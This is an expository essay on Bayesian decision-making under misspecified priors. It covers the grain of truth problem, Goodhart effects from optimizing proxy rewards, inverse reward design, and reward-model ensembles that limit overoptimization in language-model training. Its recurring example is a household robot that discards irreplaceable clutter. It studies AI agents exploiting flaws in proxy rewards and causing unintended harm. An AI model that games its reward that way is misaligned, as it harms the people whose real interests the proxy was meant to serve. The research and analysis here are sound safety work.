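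This is some comfort, but the approximation is best only for the observations the agent receives, and the robot's record of plans A and B provides no evidence about plan C.

The agent does not always end up with the best approximation, either. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) show this with a simple curve-fitting problem in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*. In one experiment, the hypotheses were polynomials of degree 0 to 50, each with random noise of the same size everywhere. For each point, they tossed a fair coin. On heads they drew *x* at random between −1 and 1 and set *y* to random noise around zero, and on tails they recorded the point (0, 0). The right curve is the flat line *y* = 0. The simplest hypothesis contains this line and has a substantial prior probability, and the only false assumption is that the noise has the same size everywhere.

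As the data accumulated, most of the probability moved to increasingly complicated curves, which predicted *y* badly. When Grünwald and van Ommen changed the set-up so that the noise really was constant, ordinary Bayesian inference worked very well. They attribute the failure to mixtures of many complicated curves, which can have a lower log loss than the best single hypothesis. The agent does well on log loss, which Bayes' rule rewards, and therefore predicts *y* badly. Their evidence comes from simulations, and they say it is still unclear how often this happens with real data. In a variant with a single large model, the agent eventually found the best hypothesis, but it needed far more data than it would have with a correct model.

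Their remedy is to learn more slowly. They raise the probability of the evidence to a power η, called the learning rate:

$$P_\eta(h \mid e) \propto P(e \mid h)^\eta\,P(h)$$

A learning rate η of 1 gives Bayes' rule, and at 0 the agent never changes its mind. Their algorithm picks η from the data, and in the polynomial experiment it picked about 0.4 and then predicted well. They found that putting a prior on η and learning it in the usual Bayesian way did not slow learning nearly enough.

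An agent with a lower learning rate still needs a good hypothesis in its hypothesis space. With a learning rate of 0.4, the agent with the two biased coins would typically have log odds of 16 instead of 40 after 10,000 tosses, which is still around ten million to one in favour of a false hypothesis. The formula also still multiplies by P(*h*), so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there at any learning rate. Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy works because their hypothesis space already contains a good curve.

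### Agents that model one another

The designer of the coin agent could easily have added a fair coin to its list. Including the truth is much harder when the agent's world contains another agent of the same kind. Kalai and Lehrer studied this case in games that the same players repeat forever while seeing one another's moves. If every player gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, and always plays a best response to her own beliefs, then play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing her strategy alone.

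The other player's real strategy is the best response to his own beliefs. So if both players choose their hypotheses from the same class of strategies, this class must contain the best responses to beliefs about the class itself. Finding a reasonably large class with this property is the grain of truth problem.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates the problem with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In any single round each player does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Take the class of strategies that cooperate until some round *t*, or until the opponent defects, and then defect forever. A player who believes that her opponent uses one of these will cooperate until she thinks he is likely enough to defect soon, and then defect forever. That strategy is also in the class, so the class has a grain of truth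 whatever the players' priors. If one adds tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class. Leike and colleagues call this typical, because a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than its environment, and two agents can't each be more powerful than the other.

One might try to include every possible strategy, but there are too many for a prior to give each of them positive probability. John Nachbar proved in 1997 and 2005 that more modest classes run into trouble too. His result covers games such as matching pennies, in which each of two players shows one side of a coin, and one player wins if the sides match while the other wins if they differ. As Wyeth and colleagues present it, no class of strategies can meet all of these conditions:

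- Learnability: each player learns to predict the others.
- Caution and symmetry: the class stays the same under simple changes to its strategies, such as swapping heads and tails.
- Purity: for every strategy in the class that uses chance, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only makes moves to which the chancy one gives at least some fixed probability.
- Consistency: each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

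Matching pennies illustrates the conflict. If one player learns to predict a deterministic opponent, she can win every round with a simple variation on his strategy. By caution and symmetry, her winning strategy is also in the class. But he is learning to predict her as well, so he should also win every round, and they can't both do so.

Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by using a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that programs can consult. A program can query it about whether some program, which may itself consult the oracle, prints a 1 with probability greater than *p*. A program could even query whether it is itself more likely to print 1 than 0, and then do the opposite. The oracle avoids a contradiction by answering such a query at random. If it answers yes half the time, the program prints 1 half the time, so neither answer is wrong. Leike and colleagues show that, with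 such an oracle, the class of strategies that programs can carry out contains every computable strategy and, for a wide range of priors, the best responses to beliefs about the class.

Wyeth, Leike, Taylor and colleagues later repaired and extended the result. The 2016 paper did not fully state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and it wrongly claimed that every player must know the others are Bayesian. The new paper proves that Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle come close to equilibrium in any computable repeated game.

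Wyeth and colleagues also answer an objection by Dean Foster and Peyton Young. In matching pennies, a rational player tosses her coin at random only if both sides are worth exactly the same to her, which almost never happens if the players' payoffs are changed by tiny random amounts. The players then don't randomize, and they either fail to predict each other or fail to exploit what they predict. Wyeth and colleagues reply that their setting does not allow payoffs to vary by arbitrary real numbers, and that the oracle can make the two sides exactly equal in value. The reply is correct, but it shows how much the solution depends on that exact equality.

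Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, go further by having agents predict their own actions along with everything else. The true universe contains the agent, so the agent's hypothesis space must include universes in which an agent makes predictions using that same space. Their version of the oracle answers questions about the agent's own predictive probabilities, such as whether the next observation will be a 1 with probability greater than *p*. They prove that a consistent oracle of this kind exists, so the agent has a grain of truth. The construction limits how often a program may consult the oracle for each action, so the agent can plan only a fixed number of steps ahead.

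### Why these solutions do not help a bounded agent

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Some reflective oracles are what Leike and colleagues call limit-computable, meaning a program can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right answer. But the program can't determine when the guesses have settled, so an agent that stops after a second, or a year, doesn't know how far off its guess is. Leike and colleagues describe their solution as purely theoretical, though they hope computable approximations will lead to practical methods.

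Bounded agents also face a simpler obstacle, which is that they run more slowly than the programs they use as models. Suppose an agent considers a thousand programs as models of another agent, and each takes a second to produce a prediction. Averaging over all of them takes a thousand seconds, so the agent is not itself one of those programs. If it meets a copy of itself, the truth is outside its hypothesis space. A faster computer would let it consider slower programs, but the copy would have the same computer and consider them too. The oracle removes this difference in running time, but no physical agent has one. Wyeth and colleagues find it hard to justify the assumption that all players share the same oracle, though they speculate that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture.

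Even with an oracle, the grain of truth may be extremely small. A common prior in this work gives a program whose shortest description takes *K* bits a weight *w* of about 2 to the power −*K*. If the simplest program that behaves like a particular household takes a million bits, ln(1/*w*) is about 693,000 nats. The guarantee still holds, but the robot might make all its mistakes before reaching a hundredth of that bound.

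Meulemans and colleagues suggest that a neural network trained on the behaviour of interacting agents is a practical counterpart of their ideal predictor, because it always returns a prediction without getting stuck in an endless regress of beliefs about beliefs. They accept that its predictions may be imperfect. Such a network also has no explicit list of hypotheses, so nobody can check whether the truth has a positive weight or how large that weight is.

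### Failures with a grain of truth

The ln(1/*w*) bound applies to predictions, and good predictions do not guarantee good choices. Suppose an agent can stay where it is and get a reward of 0.3 in every round, or leave permanently. It assigns probability 0.1 to the true hypothesis, that leaving yields a reward of 1 in every round, and 0.9 to the hypothesis that leaving never yields any reward. Its expected reward from leaving is 0.1 per round, so it stays. Both hypotheses make the same correct predictions about staying, so the agent's log loss is zero, its probabilities never change, and it keeps getting 0.7 less per round than it would by leaving.

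Leike and colleagues call a prior dogmatic if it makes an agent almost certain that any departure from its current policy will bring zero reward forever. Two agents with dogmatic priors can play matching pennies indefinitely with one always showing heads and the other repeating heads, heads, tails. The second player wins when the sides match, and so wins two rounds out of three. The first could win every round by repeating tails, tails, heads, but never tries it, even though she has a grain of truth. So Bayes-optimal agents may never learn to act optimally if one wrong move could make them permanently lose reward.

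Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling does better in this respect. An agent using this method draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for a while as if that hypothesis were true, and then draws again. The agent in the first example would soon try leaving, because it would draw the true hypothesis one time in ten. In the long run, such agents come close to best responses to one another in any computable environment, even if they did not know the game at the start.

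The drawback is that they also try things that go wrong. Leike and colleagues judge an agent by how far its prospects fall short of the best available from its current situation. By this standard, an agent that has done irreversible damage counts as optimal if it makes the best of what remains.

The household robot could fail in the same way even if it thought of H3. Suppose it gives H3 a probability of 0.01, divides the rest equally between H1 and H2, and can observe the owner's true reward for any plan it carries out, which is a generous assumption. It tries plan B and sees a reward of 6. This rules out H1, under which the reward would have been 7, but not H2 or H3, under which it is 6. The probability of H3 rises to 0.01/0.505, or about 0.02. Plan C is then worth 0.98 × 9 − 0.02 × 50, or about 7.8, against 6 for plan B, so the robot carries out plan C and discards the clutter. Thompson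 sampling would not have prevented this, because plan C is best under both H1 and H2 and the robot would rarely draw H3. The robot has a grain of truth and learns from everything it sees, but it finds out that H3 is true only by discarding the clutter.

### Misspecified priors over short horizons

Knowing that a prior contains a grain of truth tells us little about an agent that makes only a few decisions. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, give the example of a website that recommends news articles to a new visitor and may get only a handful of chances before the visitor leaves. The website's performance then depends on how far its prior is from the right one, rather than on whether the prior gives the truth any probability.

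They compare an agent that uses Thompson sampling with the right prior, the distribution from which nature really draws the environment, and one that uses the wrong prior. Let *H* be the number of decisions and *B* the largest possible difference in average reward between two acts. Let ε be the total variation distance between the two priors, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. The wrong prior then costs the agent at most

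$$2H^2\,\varepsilon\,B$$

in total expected reward. The square arises roughly because a wrong prior can distort the choice at each step, and each distorted choice changes the evidence on which all the later ones depend.

If the website has five chances, counts a click as 1, and has a prior that is wrong by 0.02, it loses at most 2 × 25 × 0.02 = 1 click out of five. With fifty chances the bound is 100 clicks, which is uninformative because only fifty are possible. Simchowitz and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

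The result applies to omitted hypotheses as well as to misjudged ones. If the right prior gives a total of 0.02 to possibilities that the agent has left out, the distance between that prior and the agent's is at least 0.02. An agent that makes only a few decisions with modest stakes can therefore leave out improbable possibilities and lose little.

The bound applies to methods such as Thompson sampling, in which a small change in the agent's probabilities leads to a small change in how often it chooses each act. It does not cover a Bayesian maximizer, which can switch acts abruptly. When H1 and H2 are equally likely, for example, the robot switches from plan C to plan B all at once as the probability of H3 rises past one in fifteen.

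For a single decision, though, a maximizer's expected loss is also at most 2ε*B*, because moving a share ε of the probability can't change the expected gap between two plans by more than that. The onlooker thinks there is one chance in five that the clutter is irreplaceable, so ε is 0.2. *B* is 56, the difference between plans B and C under H3. The bound is therefore 22.4, and the robot's expected loss, by the onlooker's estimate, is 8. If plan C would burn down the house, *B* could be a thousand times larger, and so could the loss. The robot can't use the bound to protect itself, because without H3 it would calculate *B* as 7 and ε as zero.

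## Whether uncertainty about the reward makes full maximization safe

The household robot has so far considered only two or three reward functions. A designer who distrusts her list could add many more, assign each a probability, and have the robot choose the plan with the highest expected reward across them all. Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, has argued in a series of posts that this can make restraint unnecessary.

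### The argument for maximizing without restraint

The argument has four premises:

1. A designer who writes a proxy reward also knows something about how it may differ from what she wants, and a probability distribution over reward functions can express that knowledge.
2. The agent's distribution contains all of this knowledge, including the fact that proxies tend to fail under hard optimization.
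3. Given its distribution, an agent can do no better than to choose the plan with the highest expected reward.
4. Choosing that plan does not turn its expected reward into an overestimate.

If all four hold, a rule that stops short of the maximum only throws expected reward away.

Armstrong's 2018 post *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* describes an agent with a budget of 1,000 to spread over 1,005 things that humans might care about. The agent knows that humans care about five particular things and 100 of the other thousand, but it doesn't know which 100. Each thing reaches a level equal to the square root of what the agent spends on it. An agent that maximizes the average of the five known things spends 200 on each, which raises them to about 14, and nothing on the rest. If it instead maximizes the expected average of all 105, it spends about 67 on each known thing and two thirds of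 a unit on each of the others.

Armstrong then makes some of the thousand "stiff", so that reaching a given level takes forty times the resources. The agent now almost ignores the stiff ones, although humans very probably care about some of them. Armstrong thinks human values are fragile, so that neglecting even one can be very bad. He builds this into the reward by replacing the average of the 105 levels with the lowest. With 40 stiff things, the chance that humans care about at least one is almost 99 percent, and the agent raises all 1,005 together.

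This agent is cautious while maximizing expected reward, so the argument works in this case. But all of its caution comes from the list of 1,005 things the designer gave it, which includes everything humans care about. Armstrong concedes that drawing up such a list is a challenge.

Armstrong also asked how much an agent could do with much less knowledge. The agent in *All I know is Goodhart* (2019) initially knows only that its proxy may be wrong. If every possible error is exactly as probable as its opposite, the errors cancel and the agent maximizes the proxy as if it were perfect. He then tells the agent that maximizing the proxy gives a lower true reward than some default behaviour. For example, a factory meant to make nails will make few of them if it maximizes its output of straight pieces of metal. If full maximization raises the proxy by *C* compared with the default, the error must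 outweigh that gain, so the agent no longer maximizes the proxy blindly.

A reader replied that the agent would find another plan with a very high score unless it also knew something about the structure of the errors. This seems right, because if the robot learns only that plan C is worse than plan A, it will move on to the next plan that clears out the clutter.

### Why the chosen plan's estimate is unbiased

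The fourth premise is a theorem with a short proof. Let *V*(*a*) be the true reward of plan *a*, and let *D* be everything the agent has observed, including the proxy scores. The agent's estimate of each plan is *f*(*a*) = *E*[*V*(*a*) | *D*], and it chooses the plan *a*\* with the highest estimate. Once *D* is fixed, so are all the estimates and the choice. The expected true reward of the chosen plan given *D* is therefore just *f*(*a*\*), and averaging over everything the agent might observe gives

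$$E[V(a^*)] = E[f(a^*)]$$

The agent's estimate of the value of the plan it picks is right on average, however many plans it compares. This isn't true of raw proxy scores, because the highest score is usually partly due to luck.

Both averages in the equation use the agent's own prior, and they say nothing about an agent whose prior is wrong. Suppose the true rewards of plans follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy score *s* adds an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Then

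$$E[V \mid s] = \frac{s}{1 + \sigma^2}$$

If σ is 1, a score of 4 implies an expected true reward of 2. If σ is 3, it implies 0.4. An agent that assumes σ = 1 computes 2 in either case, and nothing in its model contradicts the result.

Searching over more plans widens the gap between the value the agent expects and the value it gets. With 1,000 plans, the agent expects the best score to be about 4.6 and the plan with that score to be worth 2.3. If σ is actually 3, the best score will be about 10.2, and the agent will value that plan at 5.1 but get about 1.

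A more careful agent might treat σ as unknown and give the values 1 and 3 a probability of 1/2 each. A score of 4 is about eleven times more probable if σ is 3, so the probability of that value rises to 92 percent and the plan's estimated reward falls to 0.53. By the same calculation, a plan that scores 2.5 has an estimated reward of 0.64. The agent therefore prefers the plan with the lower score by ordinary maximization, as Armstrong would predict. But if σ is 30 for some kinds of plan, or if the errors in unusual plans are nearly always in the harmful direction, the agent's hypotheses again don't include the truth.

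Adding a second prior over the ways the first might be wrong leads to a regress. The first prior is a proxy for an ideal one that would express everything the designer knows, so maximizing under it selects plans whose faults it understates. The second prior has the same weakness. Extra levels may also add little, because the designer could have put any knowledge that improves the agent's estimates into the first level, and no level can include a possibility that nobody has thought of.

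### Checking estimates against results

The agent could instead compare its estimates with what its plans turn out to be worth. An agent is calibrated if nobody could systematically improve its estimates by adjusting them up or down based on their size. Suppose the plans it rates above 0.99 turn out to be worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated agent learns to lower such ratings, and its best option may then be a plan rated 0.989.

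Bayes' rule guarantees that an agent will stop repeating an error only under realizability. Without it, the error can persist, as it did for the agent that became certain a fair coin was biased. So if the prior has the wrong spread, Bayesian reasoning can't be relied on to correct even regressional failure.

Calibration also requires a record of results, which, like the robot's record of plans A and B, covers only plans the agent has already carried out. Suppose that σ is 1 for familiar plans and 3 for unfamiliar ones, and that one plan in twenty is unfamiliar. As long as the agent carries out familiar plans, its estimates match the results. But an unfamiliar plan is 44 times as likely as a familiar one to score above 4, so about 70 percent of the plans that score above 4 are unfamiliar. The agent's good record is no evidence about its estimates for those unfamiliar plans.

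A stricter standard would require the agent to give no estimate where it has too little evidence. That would protect it from unfamiliar plans, but an agent that refuses to consider a high-scoring plan is no longer fully maximizing.

### Outvoted hypotheses and vetoes

An agent that maximizes expected reward can choose a plan that scores 0 under the true reward function, even when that function is among its hypotheses. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1 under every hypothesis, and the agent assigns probability 0.4 to the true one. Plan X scores 0.5 under all of them. Plan Y scores 0 under the true hypothesis and 1 under the others, so its expected reward is 0.6 and the agent chooses it.

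If the true hypothesis has a probability above 1/2 and some plan is worth 1 under it, that plan has an expected reward above 1/2. A plan worth 0 under the true hypothesis has an expected reward below 1/2, so the agent never chooses it. This is not guaranteed at lower probabilities. The threshold also depends on the stakes, and for H3 and plan C it is only 1/15.

Defenders of maximization reply that such a sharp conflict is unlikely. They argue that the hypotheses that still have substantial probability all fit the same evidence, so a plan that is terrible under one of them will seldom be excellent under all the rest. This is plausible for plans similar to those in the evidence. But the hypotheses differ most in the rewards they assign to unfamiliar plans, and a strong search may well find a plan that is better than any familiar one under most hypotheses and disastrous under a few.

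The agent could combine the hypotheses differently, for instance by raising each reward to the power of its probability and multiplying the results. Plan X is then still worth 0.5, but plan Y is worth 0. Under this rule, the agent avoids any plan that is worth 0 under even one listed hypothesis, as long as it has an alternative that isn't. But a single absurd hypothesis that rates every useful plan at 0 would paralyse the agent. The agent would also no longer be maximizing expected reward.

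Another reply is that the truth need not be on the list, as long as some listed hypothesis rules out every plan the truth would rule out. The robot might lack H3 but have H4, according to which the owner wants nothing thrown away. H4 is false, but plan C is just as bad under H4 as under H3. This requirement is much weaker than realizability, and the reply seems the most promising one. But if the robot maximizes expected reward, H4 needs a probability above one in fifteen to stop plan C. If H4 can block a plan however improbable H4 is, the robot is no longer maximizing expected reward. Someone must also make sure that the listed hypotheses rule out every disastrous plan a search might find. H4, for example, would not stop the robot from storing all the clutter in a damp cellar.

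The robot could also ask its owner before acting. Suppose it has tried plan B and gives H3 a probability of 0.02, with the rest on H2. A question that settles whether H3 is true is worth up to 0.02 × 56, or about 1.1 units of reward, because the robot avoids losing 56 if the answer is yes. This is an advantage of keeping many hypotheses. Eventually, however, the answers may no longer distinguish between the remaining hypotheses, and the robot will then maximize whatever mixture is left. Without H3 or something like H4, the robot never asks about plan C, because it calculates that the answer could not change its choice.

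### Features that no listed reward function mentions

In 2020, Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell published a mathematical model of what happens to the things a proxy leaves out. Sven Neth restates and criticizes it in *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming). The model describes the world as a list of features, each with a lowest possible value. Raising a feature uses resources, which are limited. The proxy depends on only some of the features and increases with each of those.

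Under these assumptions, every feature the proxy omits is at its lowest value when the proxy is at its maximum. If an omitted feature were above its lowest value, lowering it slightly would free some of the budget without changing the proxy. Using that budget on a feature in the proxy would raise the proxy, so the proxy could not have been at its maximum.

Neth's example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, neither of which can fall below 0. The true reward is *x* + *y*, and the budget is $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. The best state within this budget has 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An agent that maximizes happiness alone ends with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. If it starts with 3 of each, it can first raise happiness to 3.58 without reducing beauty, which raises the total from 6 to 6.58. After that, each gain in happiness requires a larger loss of beauty, and the total falls to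 4.25.

A distribution over many reward functions does not help if none of them includes beauty, because the expected reward then leaves it out too. Armstrong accepts this in *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021). He writes that if an agent's target includes only world GDP and human survival, no function of those two will make the agent care about human happiness.

Suppose instead that the agent gives a probability of 0.1 to the true reward *x* + *y* and 0.9 to happiness alone. It then ends with 4.18 of happiness and 0.86 of beauty, for a total of 5.05. That is better than 4.25 but well short of 6.64. If the probability of the true reward is below one in nineteen, the agent still reduces beauty to zero, just as it would if it gave the true reward no probability at all.

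Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell asked when this process harms the true reward. Their condition, compactness, requires roughly that, ignoring the features' lower limits, any direction of change eventually exceeds the budget or pushes the true reward below any chosen level. Neth thinks this is too weak in one way and too strong in another. It is too weak because it shows only that optimization would be very harmful if the lower limits on the omitted features were low enough, and they may not be. For example, an agent that starts with 2 of each feature gains slightly by maximizing happiness, since the total rises from 4 to 4.25. The condition is too strong because it excludes any true reward that has a lower bound, although a proxy can do damage in those cases too.

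He proposes a condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some feature omitted from the proxy is now above its lowest value, and every feasible state in which that feature is at its lowest is worse than the present one. Fully maximizing the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The condition holds for the agent that starts with 3 of each feature but not for the one that starts with 2 of each. It seems a reasonable description of a household that contains irreplaceable things. The result concerns only where optimization ends, so it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

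### Inferring the reward from the proxy

Researchers have tested versions of this approach. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, had the agent work out its own distribution, treating the proxy as evidence of what the designer wants. They assume that a designer is more likely to write a given proxy the better the resulting behaviour serves her true reward in the environment she had in mind:

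$$P(\text{proxy} \mid \text{true reward}) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, E[\text{true reward of the behaviour the proxy produces}]\big)$$

β measures how good the designer is at designing rewards. If the environment she wrote the proxy for contained no lava, a true reward that punishes driving through lava explains her proxy just as well as one that ignores lava, so the agent stays uncertain about which is the true reward.

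They tested this in a simulated grid world in which a robot had to reach a target. The training map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the test maps also had 5 percent lava. A robot that was uncertain about the reward entered lava less often than one that took the proxy literally, even when it had no lava detector and had to rely on 50 raw measurements of each square. All methods did much worse when the designer defined the reward on the output of a classifier that sorted each square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

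Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot avoided lava by planning for the worst of a sample of reward functions drawn from the distribution, not by maximizing expected reward. They point out that maximizing expected reward is equivalent to maximizing the average reward function, which discards the uncertainty the method was built to provide. If a lava square is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, its average is 0, and the robot will cross it to save a step. Choosing the worst function separately at each step was considerably more reliable than choosing one for the whole path, probably because no single function then had to assign low reward to every kind of terrain.

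Planning for the worst case has drawbacks. A robot that plans this way would avoid an unfamiliar pot of gold as well as unfamiliar dangers. Its choices would also depend on which outcome is assigned zero reward, which makes no difference to an agent that maximizes expected reward.

The robot could be cautious about lava because its hypothesis space contained reward functions that penalize lava, or at least the measurements that lava produces. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say the method can't be expected to work well unless the prior gives some weight to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. They add that if the robot represented terrain only by its colour values, probably no reward function in its space would be close to the true one. A follow-up paper, *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), still assumes that the true reward lies in a given space, though the designer may pick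 her proxy from a different one.

### Ensembles of reward models

Companies often train language models with a reward model, a neural network that learns from human judgements to predict which answers people prefer. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, tested whether optimizing several reward models is safer than optimizing one. Because human judges are expensive, they used the scores of a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward. The proxies were much smaller, with 44 million parameters in the main experiments. In one version, they deliberately mislabelled a quarter of the training comparisons, because human annotators often disagree at about that rate.

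They trained five proxies and combined their scores in three ways:

- the average of the five scores
- the lowest of the five
- the average minus a penalty proportional to the variance among them

If one treats the five proxies as equally probable hypotheses, the average corresponds to Bayesian maximization.

In one test, the language model wrote up to 12,500 answers to each question, and the program kept the one with the highest combined score. With a single proxy, the true reward eventually fell as the number of answers grew. All three combinations (the average, the lowest score and the variance penalty) did better than a single proxy, by up to about 30 percent with clean labels and 75 percent with mislabelled ones. But with mislabelled data, overoptimization still occurred with the average, though not with the other two.

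Reinforcement learning, which adjusts the language model step by step towards higher scores, was harder to control. Using the lowest score or the variance penalty reduced the decline in true reward but did not remove it. Coste and colleagues prevented the decline by adding a small penalty for straying from the model's original behaviour, a form of soft optimization. With a single reward model, they needed a penalty twenty times as large and lost a good deal of performance. On mislabelled data, disagreement among the proxies grew to about two and a half times its starting level when the language model maximized their average, but rose only about 20 percent under the variance penalty. This suggests that maximizing the average led the language model to answers that some of the proxies overrated.

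Using the lowest score among several proxies protects against overoptimization as long as at least one of them does not overrate the answer. This protection fails when they all make the same mistake. Coste and colleagues trained their five proxies on identical data and varied only the random starting values of the final layer and the order of the examples. If the data contain nothing about a feature that matters, all five will probably miss it.

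If each of the five overrates a misleading answer by 3 points and also makes a small independent error, the variance among them reflects only the independent errors. The penalty is then no larger than for an honest answer, and almost all of the 3 points remain. Neth makes the same objection to any set of proxies, which can still miss features that nobody can measure. Because ensembles take extra memory and computing time, *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) aims to estimate uncertainty with less of both. That makes the penalty more practical, but the penalty would still work only if the estimate showed some uncertainty about the feature that every model missed.

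### Whether every reason for caution belongs in the distribution

In both sets of experiments, the successful agents planned for the worst case or penalized disagreement instead of simply maximizing expected reward. But Armstrong argued in a 2021 post that if designers have a good reason to think a worst-case rule will work, they can use that reason to improve the distribution, and the agent can then weigh the danger against other gains.

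A worst-case agent can't make such trade-offs. Armstrong imagines one whose reward depends on keeping many things above a critical level. If one of them has already fallen below that level, the agent will give up any amount of something else for a tiny chance of restoring it. He concedes that designers who are bad at expressing what they know might do better in practice with the cruder worst-case rule.

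A reader objected that some dangers come from an opponent. A driver crossing ground that an enemy has mined can't simply assign probabilities to the mines' positions, because the enemy will have put them where her plans are weakest. She has to look for the worst placement, much as a worst-case rule does. We can still describe her choice as maximization under a suitable model of the enemy, so the objection doesn't refute Armstrong, but it shows that the right distribution may depend on how the agent chooses.

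Armstrong's argument applies to any reason for caution that a designer can express as a probability and a payoff for each plan. The robot's best reason to avoid plan C is that it may have missed something, and that reason does not yet have a probability or payoffs attached to it.

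## Reserving probability for what has not been conceived

The robot gives all of its probability to H1 and H2, so it has none left for a possibility it has missed. An obvious fix is to reserve some, for example by giving H1 and H2 0.45 each and "something else" 0.1. Philosophers call "something else" the catch-all hypothesis, a term that goes back to Abner Shimony in 1970. It is true whenever every listed hypothesis is false.

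With a reserve, a new hypothesis does not have to start at probability zero. John Earman described in 1992 how an agent could "shave off" part of the catch-all whenever it thinks of something new. If the robot thought of H3, it might move 0.04 from the catch-all to H3, keep 0.06 for whatever else it has missed, and leave H1 and H2 at 0.45.

Earman also saw two faults in shaving. Every discovery shrinks the reserve. If the robot always gives a new hypothesis half of what remains, the first receives 0.05 and the tenth about 0.0001, though the tenth may be just as plausible. Shaving also leaves the probabilities of the old hypotheses unchanged, whereas a scientific revolution can make people doubt all their old theories at once.

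### The missing likelihood

An agent can update a hypothesis only if it knows the hypothesis's likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Romanovskiy's thesis on how Bayesians should handle new possibilities, *A-ha, I hadn’t thought of that* (2022), compares how people find likelihoods for listed hypotheses and for the catch-all. Suppose a biologist hypothesizes that the number of larvae in a plot follows a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.2. The probability of finding none is then about 0.82. The catch-all, that larvae are distributed in some other way, does not determine a probability of finding none.

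The likelihood of evidence under the catch-all is sometimes easy to find. If the only listed hypothesis is that Mary is pregnant, the catch-all is that she isn't, and the likelihood of a positive test under it is the test's false positive rate. But the catch-all to the Standard Model of particle physics includes theories nobody has formulated, and nobody can work out how probable they make a given particle decay. The philosopher Wesley Salmon wrote in 1990 of the "utter intractability" of this likelihood.

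The gap affects the listed hypotheses too. If the catch-all has prior probability τ and an unknown likelihood λ, the probability of H2 after evidence *e* is

$$P(H_2 \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid H_2)\,P(H_2)}{P(e \mid H_1)\,P(H_1) + P(e \mid H_2)\,P(H_2) + \lambda\tau}$$

Without a value for λ, the denominator is undetermined, so neither H1 nor H2 has a definite probability after the evidence. Only the ratio of their probabilities is fixed, because the denominator cancels.

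One stopgap is to set λ to the average of the likelihoods under the listed hypotheses. But if the agent weights that average by its current probabilities, the evidence is as probable under the catch-all as under the listed hypotheses together, so the catch-all's probability never changes. The agent that knew only of coins with a 40 or 60 percent chance of heads would give the catch-all the same probability after 10,000 tosses of a fair coin as before them, although the tosses fit neither of its hypotheses.

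The designer could do better by giving the catch-all some content, such as "the chance of heads is some other fixed number, and all numbers are equally probable". With a prior probability of 0.01 on this hypothesis, the agent would finish at most about 9 nats behind someone who knew the coin was fair, instead of nearly 190, and the new hypothesis would end up with almost all the probability. But this hypothesis is no longer "none of the above", because it assumes that the chance of heads is the same on every toss and so leaves out a coin that strictly alternates.

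Leah Henderson and colleagues proposed something similar for science in 2010. In their approach, a general theory generates many specific ones, including ones that no one has formulated yet. Romanovskiy points out that this needs a general theory that the investigation itself won't overturn.

### Whether the catch-all can have a probability

In the open-minded Bayesianism that Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn set out in 2016, a hypothesis is a probability distribution over the possible evidence, and the catch-all is everything that nobody has yet formulated. They accept that the catch-all's prior probability and likelihood are unknown, and give neither a definite value. An agent can carry the unknown quantities through its calculations as symbols, or it can give the catch-all no probability and make every statement conditional on one of the formulated hypotheses being true. Either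 way, it can still say how much more probable one formulated hypothesis is than another. New hypotheses can't use up the reserved probability, because its size is never specified, and Romanovskiy argues that the approach escapes both of Earman's complaints.

This is a sensible position for a scientist comparing theories, but it gives the robot little help in choosing a plan. If the robot assumes that H1 or H2 is true, plan C is still the best. If it keeps the unknown quantities, plan C is worth 10.5 × (1 − τ) plus τ times an unknown reward, and the robot can't compare that value with anything.

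In *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, de Canson denies that the catch-all is a special case. On this account, an orthodox Bayesian gives probabilities to propositions that together cover everything that could be true, including possibilities she hasn't thought about in detail. Suppose someone wonders whether a wrapped book is a novel or a collection of poems. If these don't exhaust the possibilities, the rules of probability already require her to have a degree of belief in "something else", so she isn't adding it to make room for later discoveries.

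When she first hears of short stories, "something else" splits into "short stories" and "something else still", while "novel" and "poems" stay as they were. Similarly, learning that poems can be in verse or in prose would split "poems". Other philosophers treat the first case as expansion and the second as refinement. De Canson treats both as refinement, and holds that becoming aware of a new possibility means learning to tell apart things one had lumped together.

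The usual objection is that nobody could have a principled degree of belief in a proposition with no content. De Canson replies that a person can know a good deal about a proposition without knowing its content. If a reader knows that the friend who gave her the book loves experimental literature, she has good reason to think that it is neither a novel nor poetry. A physicist who knows how many past theories have failed may reasonably expect the right theory to be one that nobody has formulated. But a person with no training in physics who hears of two rival theories understands neither any better than "some other theory". Ordinary hypotheses can also be very hard to assess.

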